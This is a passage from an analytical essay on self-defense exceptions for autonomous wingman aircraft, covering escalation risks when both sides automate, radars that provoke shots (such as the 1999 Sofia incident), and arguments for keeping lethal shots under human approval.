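The shot could still help by frightening the other side. Iraqi radar crews often shut down when they heard "Magnum", the American radio call for a HARM launch, and late in the 1991 Gulf War pilots commonly made the call when a radar locked on to them. A foreign pilot who sees a missile coming may turn away and stop guiding their own missile. This is an advantage of the middle exception, but it depends on how the pilot reacts, whereas the interceptor acts directly on the pilot's missile.

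The middle exception works much better if the wingman is closer to the enemy. A missile fired from 20 kilometers ahead of the leader would reach the fighter in 20 seconds, with 5 seconds to spare. But that position is 10 kilometers inside the other country, so the exception gives commanders a reason to send the wingman across the border.

The second fighter has not locked on or fired. Its pilot may be joining the attack, identifying the patrol or trying to stop a colleague who has made a mistake. At a closing speed of 600 meters per second, the fighter would reach the patrol in 50 seconds, and a missile fired now would take 30. The patrol's pilot is busy with the first missile and may not decide well, but waiting adds little risk as long as the wingman has interceptors left. If it has none, the patrol should already be withdrawing.

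### When both sides have automatic defenses

If the foreign fighter also has a wingman with a broad exception, a false alarm could start an exchange of fire that nobody ordered. One wingman might mistake a routine radar contact for a lock and fire a second later. The other would detect the launch and fire back. Two missiles would be in the air within a few seconds of the error, before either pilot had understood the first warning.

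A simple model shows when such an exchange dies out. Let k be the average number of automatic shots that each shot provokes. One mistaken shot then leads, on average, to this many shots in total:

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1

The average exchange ends after two shots if k is 0.5 and after ten if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the model sets no limit on the average number of shots, and in practice the exchange ends when the missiles or the aircraft run out. The model leaves out pilots, who might stop the exchange or join it.

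If both sides have narrow exceptions, k should stay low. An interceptor launched by mistake can provoke another if it flies toward the other side, but neither wingman will then attack a crew. If only one side has a narrow exception, its protection is weaker, because the other side's software may treat an interceptor as an attack and shoot the aircraft that launched it. One country's restraint therefore can't remove the danger. The neighbors could promise each other that their wingmen will fire automatically only at munitions, although neither could easily check the other's software.

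Destroying radars can also cause escalation, because attackers often want to do that first. In March 2026, a researcher told ABC News (2026) that Iran had good reason to target radars in the Gulf, since losing them would make it harder for the United States and its allies to detect and defend against missiles. A country that loses a border radar to a wingman's "defensive" shot has to judge, with less information than before, whether a larger attack is coming.

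People can sometimes stop an escalation by admitting a mistake. In 1996 the Pentagon said that its pilot had probably reacted to a false reading, and the statement eased fears of new fighting, according to the Minnesota Daily's *US defends pilots firing Iraqi missile site*. The Pentagon later decided that the reading had been genuine, but by then tensions had had time to ease, which an automatic exchange of fire would not allow.

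### Provoked shots and defended advances

An opponent who knows that a wingman will fire when a radar locks on to it can choose when and where the wingman fires. In April 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, a Yugoslav ground radar locked on to a NATO aircraft, which fired an anti-radar missile in self-defense. The missile destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, about 40 miles inside Bulgaria, which was not in the war, according to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. The Independent reported that the authorities believed a Serbian radar had provoked the shot and then switched off, leaving the missile with no signal to follow.

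No one has shown that the radar's crew meant the missile to hit Bulgaria, and they may have switched off the radar only to protect themselves. Either way, the result embarrassed NATO and did Yugoslavia almost no harm. The British government told Parliament NATO had admitted by early June that five missiles from its aircraft had fallen in Bulgaria by mistake. Hansard (1999) records no injuries from any of them. Parsch adds that an enemy may deliberately place radars near schools or hospitals, and that the risk of hitting such places often kept HARMs from being used over Kosovo. A pilot can decline a shot for that reason, but software with a broad exception would need to know what stands beside every radar to do the same.

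Provoking a wingman is less effective if it can fire without human approval only at missiles. An opponent could still make the wingman waste interceptors or reveal itself, but couldn't make it kill anyone unless the wingman misidentified an aircraft as a missile.

A government can abuse the self-defense exception by sending a wingman where others are bound to threaten it. The wingman enters contested airspace, a radar locks on to it, and it destroys the radar in what the government calls self-defense. The next patrol can then fly farther in. Each shot looks defensive on its own, but together the shots break down air defenses as a planned campaign would.

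The Iraqi no-fly zones came close to this pattern. Coalition aircraft patrolled over territory whose government had declared the zones invalid. The patrols gave Iraqi crews a reason to lock on to the aircraft, and crews that did so risked being bombed. The United States regarded Iraq as the aggressor, so the example doesn't prove abuse, but it shows that a right to defend a patrol can in practice allow aircraft to destroy whatever resists it.

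An automatic protection system can support an advance even if it never attacks anyone. DOT&E's *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program* says the US Army and Marines intend to use tanks with Trophy "to close with and destroy the enemy". Trophy is still a defense, and its automatic shots hit only munitions. Commanders are separately responsible for the tank's purpose. The same should hold for a wingman that guards a bomber. Its interceptors can be automatic, but the raid they protect needs separate authorization.

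One safeguard is to require the wingman to leave when it safely can. Coalition aircraft over northern Iraq did this for years before late 1998. "They fired and we left," a participant writes in War on the Rocks' *21 Years Later*. The article criticizes the practice as a culture of risk aversion that Iraq had time to study. The criticism is partly fair for crewed patrols, because an enemy who can drive them off with a few shots controls the airspace. It matters less for an uncrewed aircraft whose loss would kill no one, and a government that wants to hold the airspace can decide to do so openly.

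### The case for shooting the shooter

The military argument for a broad exception is that an air force that only stops missiles will lose. Breaking Defense quotes a Rafael executive who had served in Israeli tanks: "If you are only protecting yourself, the enemy will continue shooting at you." He was talking about a tank defense system that had been through 48 test shots without losing the tank.

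The earlier example supports his argument. Two interceptors together had a 91 percent chance of stopping one missile. If two are fired at each of six missiles, the chance of stopping all six is 0.91⁶, or 57 percent. An opponent with more missiles eventually wins unless something stops the firing.

Countries can also run short of defensive munitions. During the 2026 war with Iran, Israel may have used as much as 80 percent of its most advanced air defense munitions in three weeks, according to reports cited by Responsible Statecraft. Attacking launchers can reduce the demand on these defenses. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) reports, based on interviews, that US airstrikes reduced further launches for a time after a drone attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. But the launches resumed in response to Israeli attacks on targets linked to Iran, so the strikes had delayed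 further attacks without removing the reason for them.

The argument shows that someone has to deal with the shooter, but not that a machine has to do it without human approval. The American government ordered the strikes after the attack on Tower 22, and a tank crew fires the gun that Trophy has aimed. In the border scenario, an interceptor that stops the first missile gives the pilot time to decide whether to shoot the fighter that launched it.

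This reply is weakest in a mass attack, when missiles arrive too fast for a pilot to decide how to respond and surviving launchers keep firing. But in a war, commanders can declare the enemy force hostile and authorize attacks on particular aircraft or launchers before the fight begins. If they want software to choose among those targets, they can put the weapon through senior review as a means of attack.

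Jamming makes the question harder, because the pilot may be unable to order the wingman to shoot back. A wingman on its own can keep intercepting missiles while it withdraws, and its commanders can accept its loss. If the missiles are aimed at its leader, the leader's pilot can still fire at the attacker without using the link to the wingman.
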